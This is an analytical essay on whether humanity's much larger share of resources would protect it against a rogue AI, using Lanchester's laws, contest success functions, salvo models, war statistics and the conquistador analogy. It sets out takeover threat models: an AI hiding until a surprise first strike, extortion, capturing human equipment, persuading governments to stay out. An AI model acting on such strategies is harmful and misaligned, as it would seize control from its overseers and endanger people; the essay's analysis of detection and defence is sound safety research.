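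Several of the other failures arise because people are easier to hurt than software. An AI that doesn't care about people can gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems they live on. As Christiano acknowledges, the AI is somewhat vulnerable too, since humans can threaten its power supply. But an AI that serves people has to keep them alive, partly because it needs them to say what they want. It also has to protect their judgement, because if it does whatever its owner wants, an opponent can redirect it by changing the owner's mind. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but most would hate to live that way.

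A minority may also be able to extort more than its share. Christiano imagines a world where 99 per cent of agents hold one set of values and 1 per cent hold another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. If the threat works, the minority gets 50 times its original share, and the majority can't copy the tactic. Taylor's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the payoffs always add up to 1, and a destroyed world is worth nothing to anyone. Mohseni (2026) argues in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that even peaceful bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks broke down. Where one side can do the other great harm, that may be less than the weaker side had before the two met.

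An AI that doesn't care whether the world survives can also take gambles that cautious people won't. Suppose a technology would double its user's resources but had a one in ten chance of killing everyone. Humans who already hold 99 per cent of the world's resources would be foolish to use it, but a reckless AI with 1 per cent might use it anyway.

AIs with simple goals may also agree with one another more easily than people do. Christiano expects groups with different aims to reach efficient agreements eventually, but Wei Dai doubts that coordination will be so easy.

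The last failure on the list arises when the AI devotes a larger share of its resources to the contest than humans do. People use most of their resources to live. Christiano supposes that the AI has 1 per cent of all resources and devotes all of it to influencing the future, while humans devote a tenth of their 99 per cent, or 9.9 per cent of the total. The AI then accounts for 1 part in 10.9 of the combined effort, or about 9 per cent, which he rounds to 10.

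He regards this as a one-time loss that leaves the rest of the argument intact. That is true if humans set aside a tenth of their wealth and reinvest all the returns on it. If they spend part of the returns every year, an AI that spends nothing will hold a growing share of all resources. If both sides earned 10 per cent a year and humans spent half of their gains, an AI that started with 1 per cent of all resources would overtake them in about 99 years. If advanced technology raised both sides' returns to 100 per cent a year, it would take about 16 years.

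Competition among AIs can have the same effect. In Mohseni's model, AIs that leave some resources to humans grow more slowly than AIs that keep everything, so the selfish ones spread unless somebody penalises them. To stop this, the chance of catching a selfish AI, multiplied by the fraction of its resources that overseers confiscate, must be at least the share that generous AIs give up. If generous AIs leave humans 20 per cent, catching half of the selfish ones and taking 30 per cent of their resources isn't enough, because the expected penalty is only 15 per cent, but taking half of their resources would be enough. The majority can therefore cancel the selfish AIs' growth advantage without saving as much as they do, if it can find them. Using AIs as overseers gets riskier as selfish ones spread, because some of the overseers will then be selfish too.

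### Two duellists

A commenter on Christiano's post made a simpler objection, using a duel as an analogy. A slow gunfighter isn't worried about facing a fast one because he plans to steal his opponent's strategy. But that strategy is to shoot first, and the fast gunfighter shoots him before he has drawn, so he learns it too late to copy it.

One commenter compared the conflict to a gunfight between two people with equal resources, including speed. If one realises too late that the other means to shoot first, he still dies, and he can't copy the strategy that killed him. The commenter applied this to a rogue AI that hides from the people who control 99 per cent of the world's resources and then destroys them in a single attack they can't block. Humans could likewise destroy the AI with overwhelming force, but only if they knew it existed. The commenter thought that even 0.25 per cent of the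 world's resources would give such an attacker a high chance of victory, because current technology favours attackers, but offered no calculation for this figure.

Another reader replied that the objection misreads the assumption, which is that if the AI has a good strategy, humans have an equally good one, not that humans should imitate the AI. The slow gunfighter's mistake was waiting to see what the other man did. The reply is right about what the assumption means, and Taylor's proof doesn't involve waiting either, since all the groups act at once. But the reply doesn't help people who don't know they are in a duel. They have a good strategy available, in the sense that the first player in Hex has one, but no reason to look for it.

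Others thought Christiano had already dealt with the problem under human fragility, recklessness and spending on other goals. These factors explain why an AI might be willing to use a weapon that humans wouldn't, but they have little to do with secrecy, which makes the duel so one-sided. Christiano allows for the objection elsewhere. He argues that today's decisions affect the long-term future mostly by changing how much influence different preferences have, and adds in brackets that they can also do so by causing extinction.

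A better reply is that a majority doesn't have to match a minority's strategy if it can stop the minority from acting. Shah notes that humans could do better than 99 per cent by agreeing to shut down any unaligned AI they find. In the number-naming game, a bare majority took nearly everything. A government with police and control of the power grid may be in a similar position against one escaped system. Defenders can also use different methods from attackers. Someone trying to break into a computer looks for a mistake in its software, while the defender can prove mathematically that whole classes of mistakes are absent, as engineers did for a small operating-system core called seL4. The difference can also favour the attacker, since preventing a pandemic may take more resources than causing one.

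### What has to be equal

The possibility of a first strike doesn't by itself refute Taylor's argument. Imagine 99 human groups and one AI, all equally strong, and suppose that whichever strikes first can disable all the others. All of them know this and are trying to strike first. By symmetry each has a 1 per cent chance of winning, so the chance that some human group wins is 99 per cent. This is the result Christiano hoped for, except that humans get a 99 per cent chance of winning instead of 99 per cent of the future.

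Now suppose that only the AI knows about the contest. The 99 human groups aren't trying to be first, since they have no wish to disable one another and know of no other opponent. The AI can prepare for as long as it stays hidden and strike when it is ready. Another hundred human groups would not improve humanity's chances if they were equally unaware.

Telling everyone about the AI would remove most of the imbalance in information and timing, but not the imbalance in what each side can do to the other. People can't bomb every computer that might hold a copy of the AI without wrecking services they depend on, whereas the AI could use a weapon that kills people and leaves machines intact. Using it while the AI still needed human labour would threaten the AI's own survival, which gives humanity some protection. But the 99 per cent of resources that humans own would protect them in this way only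 as long as the machines included in that share couldn't run without people.

A small calculation shows how much depends on finding the AI. Let *f* be the chance that humans find the AI and shut it down before it strikes. Let *s* be the chance that a strike they fail to prevent ends human control for good, whether or not the AI survives. Suppose that if the strike fails, humans destroy the AI and keep everything. Then the chance that they lose everything is

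(1 − *f*) × *s*.

Christiano's argument implies an expected loss of at most 1 per cent, but this bound holds only if *f* is at least 1 − 0.01 ÷ *s*.

| Chance that an unprevented strike succeeds | Chance humans need of finding the AI first |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 98% |
| 100% | 99% |

Humans can tolerate missing every hidden AI if a surprise attack would almost certainly fail, but no more than one in fifty if an attack would work half the time.

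The humans' 99 per cent share doesn't appear in the formula, so it matters only if it changes *f* or *s*. A rich society can pay for more people and machines to watch its data centres, and it can keep spare power stations and medical supplies in enough places that no single attack reaches them all. But it has to do this before the strike, possibly before anyone is sure there is an opponent.

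## How numbers, quality and mobilisation combine in models of conflict

If humans find the AI before it strikes, or survive the strike, they can fight back, and their 99 per cent of resources then matters directly. How much it matters depends on how far quality can make up for numbers. Engineers, economists and naval officers have built simple models of that trade-off, and we can use them to check premise (4), that the side that brings more to bear wins.

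In the examples below, the AI has one unit of resources and humans have 99, as in Christiano's case. Each unit stands for many machines or people, because the first model works with averages.

### Lanchester's square law

In a fight with swords, each soldier faces roughly one opponent at a time, and extra soldiers mostly wait behind the line. Guns let many soldiers shoot at one target. The British engineer Lanchester (1916), in *Aircraft in Warfare*, worked out how much this increases the value of having more soldiers.

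Let *A* be the number of AI units still fighting and *H* the number of human units. Each AI unit destroys *a* human units a day, and each human unit destroys *h* AI units a day. Every unit can fire at any enemy unit, and nobody wastes shots on a target that is already out of action. Then the two sides shrink at these rates:

d*A*/d*t* = −*hH*

d*H*/d*t* = −*aA*

The winner follows in four steps:

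1. In a short time d*t*, the AI loses *hH* d*t* units and the humans lose *aA* d*t*.
2. The quantity *aA*² therefore falls by 2*aA* × *hH* d*t*, and *hH*² falls by 2*hH* × *aA* d*t*.
3. These two amounts are the same, so the difference between *aA*² and *hH*² never changes.
4. Whichever quantity is larger at the start is still above zero when the other reaches zero, and that side wins.

So the AI wins if *a*/*h* is greater than (*H*/*A*)². If it has 1 unit against the humans' 99, its unit has to be more than 99² = 9,801 times as effective as each human unit.

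In Lanchester's square law, numbers count twice because an extra unit both fires at the enemy and draws fire away from the rest of its side. Lanchester gives the example of a machine-gunner who does as much damage as 16 riflemen. Replacing a battalion of 1,000 riflemen takes 250 of these gunners, although 63 would match the battalion's firepower. More are needed because each gunner faces the fire that would have been spread over four riflemen, so he lasts only a quarter as long.

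The ratio *a*/*h* covers protection as well as firepower, since *h* is smaller when the AI's units are harder to hit. If the AI's units were 99 times as destructive as the humans' and 99 times as hard to destroy, the ratio would be 9,801. *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992) credits an American naval officer, J. V. Chase, with finding the same rule in 1902. If one fleet has twice as many ships as another, each ship in the smaller fleet must be twice as strong in both attack and defence to match it.

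Only units that fight appear in the equations. If humans commit 1 per cent of their 99 units, they have 0.99 units in the field against the AI's one, and the AI can win with units no better than theirs.

It also matters whether the human units fight together. Lanchester showed that an army of 50,000 can fight one of 40,000 and then another of 30,000 and come out even, because 40² + 30² = 50². If the two smaller armies join up first, they have nearly twice its strength. Squaring the parts separately always gives less than squaring the whole, so if humans arrive as 99 groups of one unit each, the AI needs a ratio of only 99. If a share *s* of the human units fights, in *n* equal groups that arrive one after another, the AI needs

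*a*/*h* > (99*s*)² ÷ *n*.

| Share of human resources that fights | As one force | As 10 separate forces | As 99 separate forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,801 | 980 | 99 |
| 10% | 98 | 9.8 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Where the figure is below 1, the AI could win even with worse units than the humans have. The calculation ignores whatever happens between battles, so it assumes that the AI repairs nothing and that later groups learn nothing from earlier defeats.

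Lanchester also considered fighting at long range, where each side knows roughly where the enemy is but can't pick out individual targets. Extra units then give the enemy more to hit, which cancels the benefit of spreading the enemy's fire over more units. Strength becomes the number of units times their effectiveness. Under this "linear law", the AI's units must be 99 times as effective as the humans' to match the whole human force, whether that force arrives together or in pieces.

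The larger side therefore gains a lot by getting close enough to aim. Suppose 100 machine-gunners face 1,200 riflemen at long range. The riflemen lose 16 men for each gunner they hit, so they run out first. But if they rush forward and lose half their men on the way, the 600 who arrive have a strength of 600² = 360,000 against the gunners' 16 × 100² = 160,000, and they win. Against a rogue AI, getting close enough to aim would mean finding the particular computers it runs on.

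Records of real battles don't fit the square law very well. Hughes reports that analysts broadly agree it fails for land combat, where defenders use the terrain and a lot of firing serves to keep the enemy's heads down. He thinks it fits gunfire between ships much better. Horwood, MacKay and Price used data from several air campaigns and found that air combat doesn't follow the law either, and that attack and defence behave differently. So 9,801 is best treated as a figure that favours the larger side.

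### Reinforcements

Nobody joins the battle late in Lanchester's equations. Vandenbroucke (2023), in *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare*, adds a steady flow of new weapons to each side, and finds that the result reproduces the pattern of shipping losses in the Pacific War well. If humans add *x* units a month and the AI adds none, the AI wins when

√*a* × *A* > √*h* × *H* + *x*/√*a*,

with *a* and *h* now counted per month.

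Suppose each side starts with one unit in the field, and a human unit takes ten months on average to destroy an AI unit, so *h* is 0.1. Without reinforcements, the AI wins if its units are at all better than the humans'. If humans add one unit a month, the AI's units must be about 14 times as effective as the humans' for the AI to win. If humans add ten a month, the AI's units must be about 111 times as effective.

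If both sides destroy each other ten times as fast, with one new human unit still arriving each month, the ratio the AI needs falls from 14 to 2.6. The benefit of reinforcements depends on how many arrive in the time one human unit takes to destroy one AI unit, so they help the humans less in a fast war. An AI that could choose the pace would therefore want a short war. How quickly people have mobilised in past wars is a separate question.

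### Formulas that give a probability

In Lanchester's model the stronger side always wins, which is unrealistic when the two sides are close. Economists use "contest success functions", formulas that turn each side's effort into a chance of winning. Gordon Tullock introduced the most common one to study people who compete for political favours, and Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that it applies equally to wars, strikes and lawsuits. With an allowance for quality, it is

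*p* = (*eA*)^*m* ÷ ((*eA*)^*m* + *H*^*m*).

Here *p* is the AI's chance of winning, or its share of the prize if the two sides can split it. *A* and *H* are the resources each side commits, and *e* is the number of human units that one AI unit is worth. The exponent *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A side with twice the strength has odds of two to one when *m* is 1 and four to one when *m* is 2.

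The table gives *p* when the AI commits its one unit.

| *e* | Share of the humans' 99 units committed | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 10% | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 10 | 100% | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 10 | 1% | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 100 | 10% | 76% | 91% | 99% |
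| 100 | 1% | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

The 1 per cent in the first row, with *m* = 1, is Christiano's result. Several rows have matching results because a tenfold cut in what humans commit helps the AI exactly as much as a tenfold rise in *e*. A high *m* protects humans only while they have more strength in the fight than the AI, and makes their position worse once they have less.

The AI matches the whole human force at *e* = 99, whereas the square law gave *a*/*h* = 9,801. The two results agree. In Vandenbroucke's version of Lanchester's model, a side's strength is its number of weapons times the square root of its effectiveness, so *e* corresponds to √(*a*/*h*), and the square root of 9,801 is 99. Saying that an AI would be "a hundred times better" at fighting is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker specifies *e* or *a*/*h*. Hirshleifer notes that the formula gives Lanchester's certain victory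 as *m* grows without limit.

Tullock's formula has an odd consequence for an AI that nobody has noticed. If humans commit nothing, the AI wins for certain, however little it commits. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative that depends on the difference between the two sides instead of their ratio. For units of equal quality it is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*k*(*H* − *A*))),

where *k* sets how much each unit of the lead counts. With *k* = 0.04, a value from Hirshleifer's own examples, an AI that commits one unit against nothing has a 51 per cent chance, and against 99 units a 2 per cent chance.

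Hirshleifer thought that ratio models suit an open battlefield where everyone is well informed, while difference models suit conflicts where there are places to hide, information is poor and victors get tired or distracted. Even an unopposed conqueror has to find what it wants to take. A conflict with eight billion people spread over every continent seems closer to the second kind, which is some reason to think that an AI could surprise everyone and still not win everything. That reason is weaker if the AI wants people dead and doesn't need to find or keep their property.

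### The paradox of power

Both formulas take each side's effort as given, but a side can choose how much to spend. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poor or small contenders often gain on rich ones because they have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. The rich side pulls further ahead only if *m*, the decisiveness of conflict, is high enough.

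The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* contain a version that makes the calculation short. Two sides compete for a prize that neither yet owns, worth 100 units. The humans own 99 units and the AI owns 1, their units are equally good, and *m* is 1. If the humans spend *u* and the AI spends *v*, the humans expect to gain

100*u* ÷ (*u* + *v*) − *u*.

This is largest when *u* = √(100*v*) − *v*. If the AI spends its one unit, the humans do best to spend 10 − 1 = 9. A tenth unit would raise their chance of winning from 90 to 90.9 per cent, a gain worth only about 0.9 units. The AI's best reply to 9 would be to spend 21, but it has only 1, so it spends that. It then has a 10 per cent chance of winning the prize, though it started with 1 per cent of the resources.

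Christiano assumed that humans would devote a tenth of their resources to the contest. In this model, they rationally choose to spend slightly less. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the paradox of power on people in a laboratory and found support for it.

However, this result depends on the size of the prize. In a war for survival, winning might be worth far more to each side than everything it owns. If both sides valued it at 10,000 units, the humans would do best to spend √10,000 − 1 = 99, which is all they have, and the AI's chance would fall back to 1 per cent. *Fighting against the odds* (Mehlum and Moene, 2005) makes a related point about fights in which the winner gets an advantage in later ones, of which a takeover is an extreme example. The real stakes are then larger than the immediate prize, and conclusions drawn from a single contest can reverse.

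So the paradox is a poor reason to expect humans to hold back once they know they could lose everything. It gives more reason to expect restraint before then, when a company or government sees a rogue AI as a routine business expense and weighs each extra guard or shutdown against the output it would lose.

### Salvoes

Warships once wore each other down with gunfire, but a missile attack arrives in a single pulse (U.S. Naval Institute, *Punching Combat's Equations*, 1991). Hughes, a retired US Navy captain, built a model of this kind of fighting. According to Wills (2022), the model has become a standard way to understand missile combat at sea.

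Suppose *A* ships attack *D* ships. Each attacker fires *g* well-aimed missiles, each defender stops *z* of them, and *w* hits put a ship out of action. The number of defenders lost is

Δ*D* = (*gA* − *zD*) ÷ *w*,

but never less than zero or more than *D*. A ship out of action may still float, though it can no longer fight.

Suppose two ships fire first, each launching eight well-aimed missiles at a fleet of six ships. Each of the six can stop one missile, and one hit disables it. The defenders stop six of the sixteen missiles, and the other ten are enough to disable the whole fleet before it fires. If each defender could stop two missiles, four would get through and two ships would survive. If each could stop three, the fleet could stop up to eighteen and would lose no ships.

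The outcome swings from total loss to no loss because the defence can stop only a fixed number of missiles, and every missile beyond that number hits. When an attack is close to that limit, a small improvement in quality can decide the battle, whereas in Lanchester's model it would change the losses only slightly.

Hughes adds terms for how well each side can find the other and how alert the defenders are. Let *σ* be the share of the attackers' striking power that they can use with the information they have, and *δ* the share of their defences that the defenders have ready. Then

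Δ*D* = (*σgA* − *δzD*) ÷ *w*.

At full alert, the six ships that can stop three missiles each lose nothing to a salvo of sixteen. At half alert, the same ships with the same weapons stop only nine, and the seven missiles that get through put the whole fleet out of action. If the larger fleet can't find its attackers, its own *σ* is zero and its missiles do no damage.

Hughes illustrates the value of shooting first with the aircraft carriers of 1942, when one carrier's planes could disable about one enemy carrier. Suppose three carriers meet two. If the larger side strikes first, it disables both opponents and loses nothing. If the smaller side strikes first, the larger side has only one carrier left to fight two. If both strike at once, the larger side wins but loses two carriers. Under continuous gunfire, it would have lost the equivalent of only about three-quarters of a carrier.

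Even so, Hughes found that numbers were the most consistently useful advantage. A fleet outnumbered two to one breaks even in an exchange of salvoes only if each of its ships has twice an enemy ship's striking power, defences and ability to absorb hits. By the same algebra, one ship against 99 would need 99 times as much of all three.

An attacker that strikes first can do without the defences and the toughness, but it still needs the reach. To disable 99 ships that can each stop one missile and are each disabled by one hit, a single attacker would need 198 accurate shots, or 99 if nobody on the ships was on watch. An AI that hopes to beat a much larger opponent in one blow therefore needs an attack that reaches almost all of it. Against humanity, the attack would have to spread by itself or damage systems on which everyone depends, because the AI couldn't target eight billion people one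 at a time.

### What the formulas leave out

In all these models, weapons can be destroyed but not captured, which may be the largest omission when the models are applied to AI. Suppose the AI has one unit and destroys nine of the humans' 99. It then faces 90, and under the square law it needs a ratio of 90² = 8,100, not much less than before. If it instead captures the nine and uses them as effectively as its own, it has 10 units against 90 and needs a ratio of only 9² = 81. The drones in the earlier example, which stopped obeying people, would count as captured.

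Persuasion hardly appears in these models either. In Vandenbroucke's model, a war can end when one side gives up after losing a certain number of people, but that number is fixed in advance. An AI that was good at persuasion might lower it, or convince some governments never to join the war. In the square-law table, that would reduce the share that fights and divide the remaining forces.

These models treat hiding only as an input. Lanchester says the square law doesn't apply to a small force that is concealed or dug in, because the larger force can't bring its weapons to bear. Hughes can represent a hidden attacker by setting *σ* to zero for its opponent, but his equations don't predict how likely the attacker is to be hidden.

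There is also no evidence for a particular value of *e*. Nobody has fought a superintelligence, and even ordinary human skill is hard to put into these equations. Lanchester thought the method suited differences between weapons, but not differences in training or morale. Thomas Beall, a naval officer whose work Hughes describes, reproduced 14 sea battles from the two world wars with simple models, but he had to supply which ships fired, when, at what, and how often they hit. Hughes writes that no model, however detailed, can predict a battle without those facts. The Dupuy Institute, which studies past wars, similarly criticises combat models in general because very little is known from evidence about how combat works.

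A single *e* also assumes that the AI is better by the same factor at everything. It might be worth a thousand people at finding flaws in software and less than one at unloading a ship. If a war needs both, the AI's strength depends on how far it can substitute one for the other, so averaging the two numbers would be misleading.

Two people can therefore agree that humans own 99 times as much as the AI and still expect opposite results. They may disagree about how much of that humans would commit in time, whether humans would fight as one force, whether they could find and attack the AI, how much of their equipment would end up under the AI's control, or how large *e* is. Most arguments about superintelligence concentrate on *e*, which has the least evidence behind it. But in the square-law table, the ratio the AI needs falls from 9,801 to 9.8 if humans commit a tenth of their resources in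 ten separate forces, however clever the AI is.

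## How often the better-resourced side has won

In conflicts between people, the side with more resources has usually won, though less reliably than premise (4) suggests. The exact record depends on how researchers measure resources and define a win.

### Counting what a country has

The standard yardstick is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, which *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter published online, describes as the measure that conflict researchers use most. It has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. The data, in Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, cover the years from 1816 to 2022. A country's score is the average of its shares of the six world totals:

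CINC = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅ + *s*₆) ÷ 6.

A country with 12 per cent of the world total on three components and 6 per cent on the other three scores 0.09.

People and steel count for a lot in this average. The Soviet Union scored higher than the United States on CINC for most of the 1970s and 1980s, shortly before the Soviet collapse. CINC leaves out morale, diplomacy and the quality of government, which are three of the nine components of national power that the political scientist Hans Morgenthau listed.

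Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* that the capability ratio, the usual way of comparing two countries' scores, is barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes end. This is a hard test because the disputes include threats and shows of force, and most end in stalemate. Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build a new measure from the same underlying data, and it did about ten times better than the ratio. So data on resources do help predict who will win, but the ratio loses most of that information.

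Wilson Quarterly (2010) similarly reports that material resources have predicted the winners of battles no better than a coin toss. The political scientist Michael Beckley found that income per head was the best single predictor of victory in 381 battles fought since 1900.

Beckley (2018) argues in *The Power of Nations* that net resources are what matter, because a country has to feed its people, run its economy and keep order at home before it can spend anything on a rival. For example, a country of a billion people who each produce $1,000 a year and need $900 of it would have a surplus of $100 billion. A country of 50 million people who each produce $10,000 and need $2,000 would have half the output but a surplus of $400 billion.

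Records for most of history are too poor to do this subtraction, so Beckley uses a stand-in, GDP multiplied by GDP per head. By this measure, the smaller country in the example is ahead by five to one, close to the true four to one. He found that the measure matched the winners of past wars and disputes more often than GDP or CINC did.

The stand-in is still crude. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China's output in 1870 was nearly twice Britain's, but that its output per head was only a sixth as large. Multiplying the two puts Britain ahead by about three to one, which fits a period when Britain was dictating terms to China. For 1850 the same calculation gives a tie, although Britain had easily won the First Opium War eight years earlier.

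Neither measure was designed for an AI, and both give absurd results when applied to one. A rogue AI that used 1 per cent of the world's energy, but had no people, steel, soldiers or military budget, would score 0.0017 on CINC however capable it was. Beckley's stand-in equals GDP squared divided by population, so an automated economy with no people would score as infinitely powerful.

The idea of net resources applies better to a conflict with a rogue AI. Christiano already allowed for people spending most of what they have on living. But a rogue AI can't put all its resources into the conflict either, especially while it is hiding. It can't use its chips openly, it has to pay or deceive people whenever it needs something moved, and it has to turn down profitable work that might attract attention. Until it no longer needs to hide, its net resources could be even smaller than its gross resources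 suggest.

### Wars won by the weaker side

The best-known study of lopsided wars is by Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's total, because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. He kept the wars in which the stronger side was still ahead by at least five to one. These are the results in Arreguín-Toft's later book of the same name:

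| Period | Number of wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% |
| 1800–2003 | 200 | 71.5% |

Sides with a lead of more than five to one have recently won only about half the time, which seems to weaken premise (4), but an average over all such wars is a poor guide to a much more unequal contest. The measure multiplies population by armed forces and halves the stronger side's total, so a side passes the threshold if it has 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers. The United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times its armed forces, a ratio of 49 to one on this measure. A side with 99 times as much of both, the ratio in Christiano's example, would be ahead by about 4,900 to one.

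The results depend even more on how winning is defined. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side. That is reasonable if the stronger side was trying to conquer someone and gave up. The stronger side typically was trying to conquer, and by another scholar's count, the weaker side started only eleven of the wars in the 2001 study. North Vietnam won because the Americans withdrew, and it had no prospect of governing the United States. A hidden AI that survived a long search would have won in this sense. A takeover is a much larger achievement, and the table contains little evidence about how often weaker sides manage anything like it.

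The selection of cases distorts the record in both directions. A conflict has to cause about 1,000 battle deaths a year to count as a war, so the list leaves out every dispute in which the weaker side saw that it would lose and gave in. That makes strong countries look less successful than they are. But Arreguín-Toft also dropped the few wars in which the two sides' forces became much more equal during the fighting. This rule would exclude a war in which the weak side grew by capturing its opponent's resources, which is the kind of conflict that people who worry about AI have in mind. He also acknowledges that many civil and colonial wars have no record of troop numbers or strategies.

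Arreguín-Toft explains the upsets by strategy. A side using a direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's forces, while one using an indirect approach, such as guerrilla war or the bombing of cities, tries to break the enemy's will. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the time when both sides chose the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of the time when they chose opposite ones. Wars in which the approaches differed also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average against 2.7, and Arreguín-Toft thinks delay favours the weak because the stronger side's public expected a quick victory.

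In Vietnam, American troops destroyed North Vietnamese regular units in nearly every large battle. The North then shifted more of its effort to guerrilla war, but the Americans still mostly hunted for units to destroy, and they lost patience.

This theory explains only a small part of the trend. Wars with opposite approaches rose from 5.9 per cent of the total in the early nineteenth century to 22.2 per cent after 1950. If the stronger side wins 76 per cent of wars with similar approaches and 37 per cent of wars with opposite ones, that shift should have lowered its success rate by about 6 percentage points, but the rate fell by 39.

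In an older theory, Andrew Mack argues that strong countries lose small wars because their survival isn't at stake, so their voters or elites tire of the war first. Arreguín-Toft objects that this can't explain why the record changed over time. But if Mack is even partly right, the record of weak sides overstates a rogue AI's chances, because people who knew they were fighting for survival couldn't simply withdraw. Guerrillas also need a sanctuary and a population willing to supply them. For an AI, these would be computers that nobody inspects and people or companies that keep paying the electricity bill, and humans could take away both once they knew where to look.

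### How forces are used

Skill in using forces may account for some of what the counts miss. Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that, since about 1900, weapons have been so lethal that troops who mass in the open die too quickly for their numbers to help. Armies survive by using what he calls the modern system, in which small units spread out, use cover, and move while others fire to make the enemy take cover, and commanders keep reserves well behind the front. The system is hard to learn, and some armies never master it.

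Biddle tested the theory on three battles that, according to Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, seem to favour the rival theories that numbers or technology decide the outcome. In March 1918 the Germans broke through on the Somme after attacks on the Western Front had stalled for more than three years. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British attacked with more than a thousand tanks and failed to break out of Normandy. The third was the American-led victory over Iraq in 1991. Biddle also simulated part of that war on a computer and found that American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis prepared their positions properly.

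A difficulty with theories of this kind is that analysts usually know who won before they judge how well each side used its forces. Biddle thought the study of war rested on "a weak foundation" of evidence, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016). He notes that even the closest public forecast of American casualties before the 1991 Gulf War was more than twice the real number, and some were over 200 times too high.

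The formulas for conflict used a fixed value for *e*, the number of human units that one AI unit is worth. If Biddle is right, *e* depends on what both sides do. An attack that destroys a crowded army may do little to a dispersed one with the same equipment. People could therefore lower *e* without gaining resources, for instance by not running every hospital, port and power station on the same software. An AI could raise it by finding a technique that its opponents haven't learned to counter.

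### Three small expeditions

Writers on AI often turn to the sixteenth century for more extreme cases than these. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that three Iberian commanders show how a tiny force can take over a large part of the world. The force sizes are his, taken from Wikipedia.

| Commander | European force | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, from 1519 | about 500 men, 13 horses, a few cannon | the Aztec empire, with several million people | its capital fell in 1521 |
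| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 men | the Inca empire, which was larger | full Spanish control by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, from 1506 | usually about 1,000 men | ports and states around the Indian Ocean | a chain of captured ports |

Cortés marched to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, and took the emperor hostage in his own palace. Pizarro took the Inca emperor hostage at their first meeting, then gave orders through him for months. Albuquerque used ships to seize harbours from which Portugal could control trade.

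Kokotajlo thinks the Spanish and Portuguese had better technology than their opponents, but not by enough to explain their conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it, and gone home, even though they knew the country far better than he did. He attributes the difference to cunning in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The Spanish and Portuguese had been making such conquests for decades, while their opponents had never seen one.

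Kokotajlo infers that an AI might take over with very few resources and without miraculous technology. It would need roughly the advantage in planning and persuasion that Cortés had over his opponents. It wouldn't need much data either, since Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed and learned as he went. Rivalry between AIs wouldn't make people safe. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves, yet both conquests went ahead. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between ordinary humans and humans with AI advisers, in which the advisers end up as the real rulers.

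The point about data is probably the least important of these today. AI developers train their systems on an enormous amount of human writing, so a rogue AI would know far more about people than Cortés knew about the Aztecs. People would know much less about the AI than it knew about them.

### What the historians add

The most common objection concerns disease. Europeans brought smallpox and other infections to which the peoples of the Americas had no immunity, and these killed most of the population over the following century. Kokotajlo replied that disease explains less than it seems to. If an empire outnumbered its attackers by 10,000 to one and an epidemic killed 90 per cent of its people, it would still outnumber them by 1,000 to one. A critic answered that such an empire would also lose its chain of command, so its strength would fall by much more than 90 per cent.

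The timing of the epidemics supports Kokotajlo better in Mexico than in Peru. Cortés had made his first alliances, taken the emperor hostage and fled the capital before smallpox struck it in the autumn of 1520. But the epidemic killed the next emperor and many of the city's defenders before the siege that decided the war. In Peru, an epidemic (probably smallpox) appears to have killed the Inca emperor and his chosen heir several years before Pizarro's march. Two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war, and Pizarro arrived just as it ended.

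Kokotajlo's other reply was that Albuquerque had no help from disease. This is true, but Albuquerque's case is the least like a takeover. He conquered ports, and his advantage lay mainly at sea, where few local ships could match Portuguese ones. Kokotajlo says the plan to seize the region's strategic ports was complete by 1513, but Albuquerque failed to take Aden that year and secured Hormuz only in 1515. The plan was meant to shut everyone else out of the trade, and it never did so for long. By the middle of the century, large amounts of pepper were again reaching Europe through the Red Sea.

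Native allies are a more serious problem for the argument. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors at the final siege of Tenochtitlán, against between 80,000 and 300,000 defenders. Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of their own side, and the two armies may have been equal in size. The siege shows that a side can start with almost nothing and finish with far more, but it doesn't contradict premise (4), because the winning side had a huge army.

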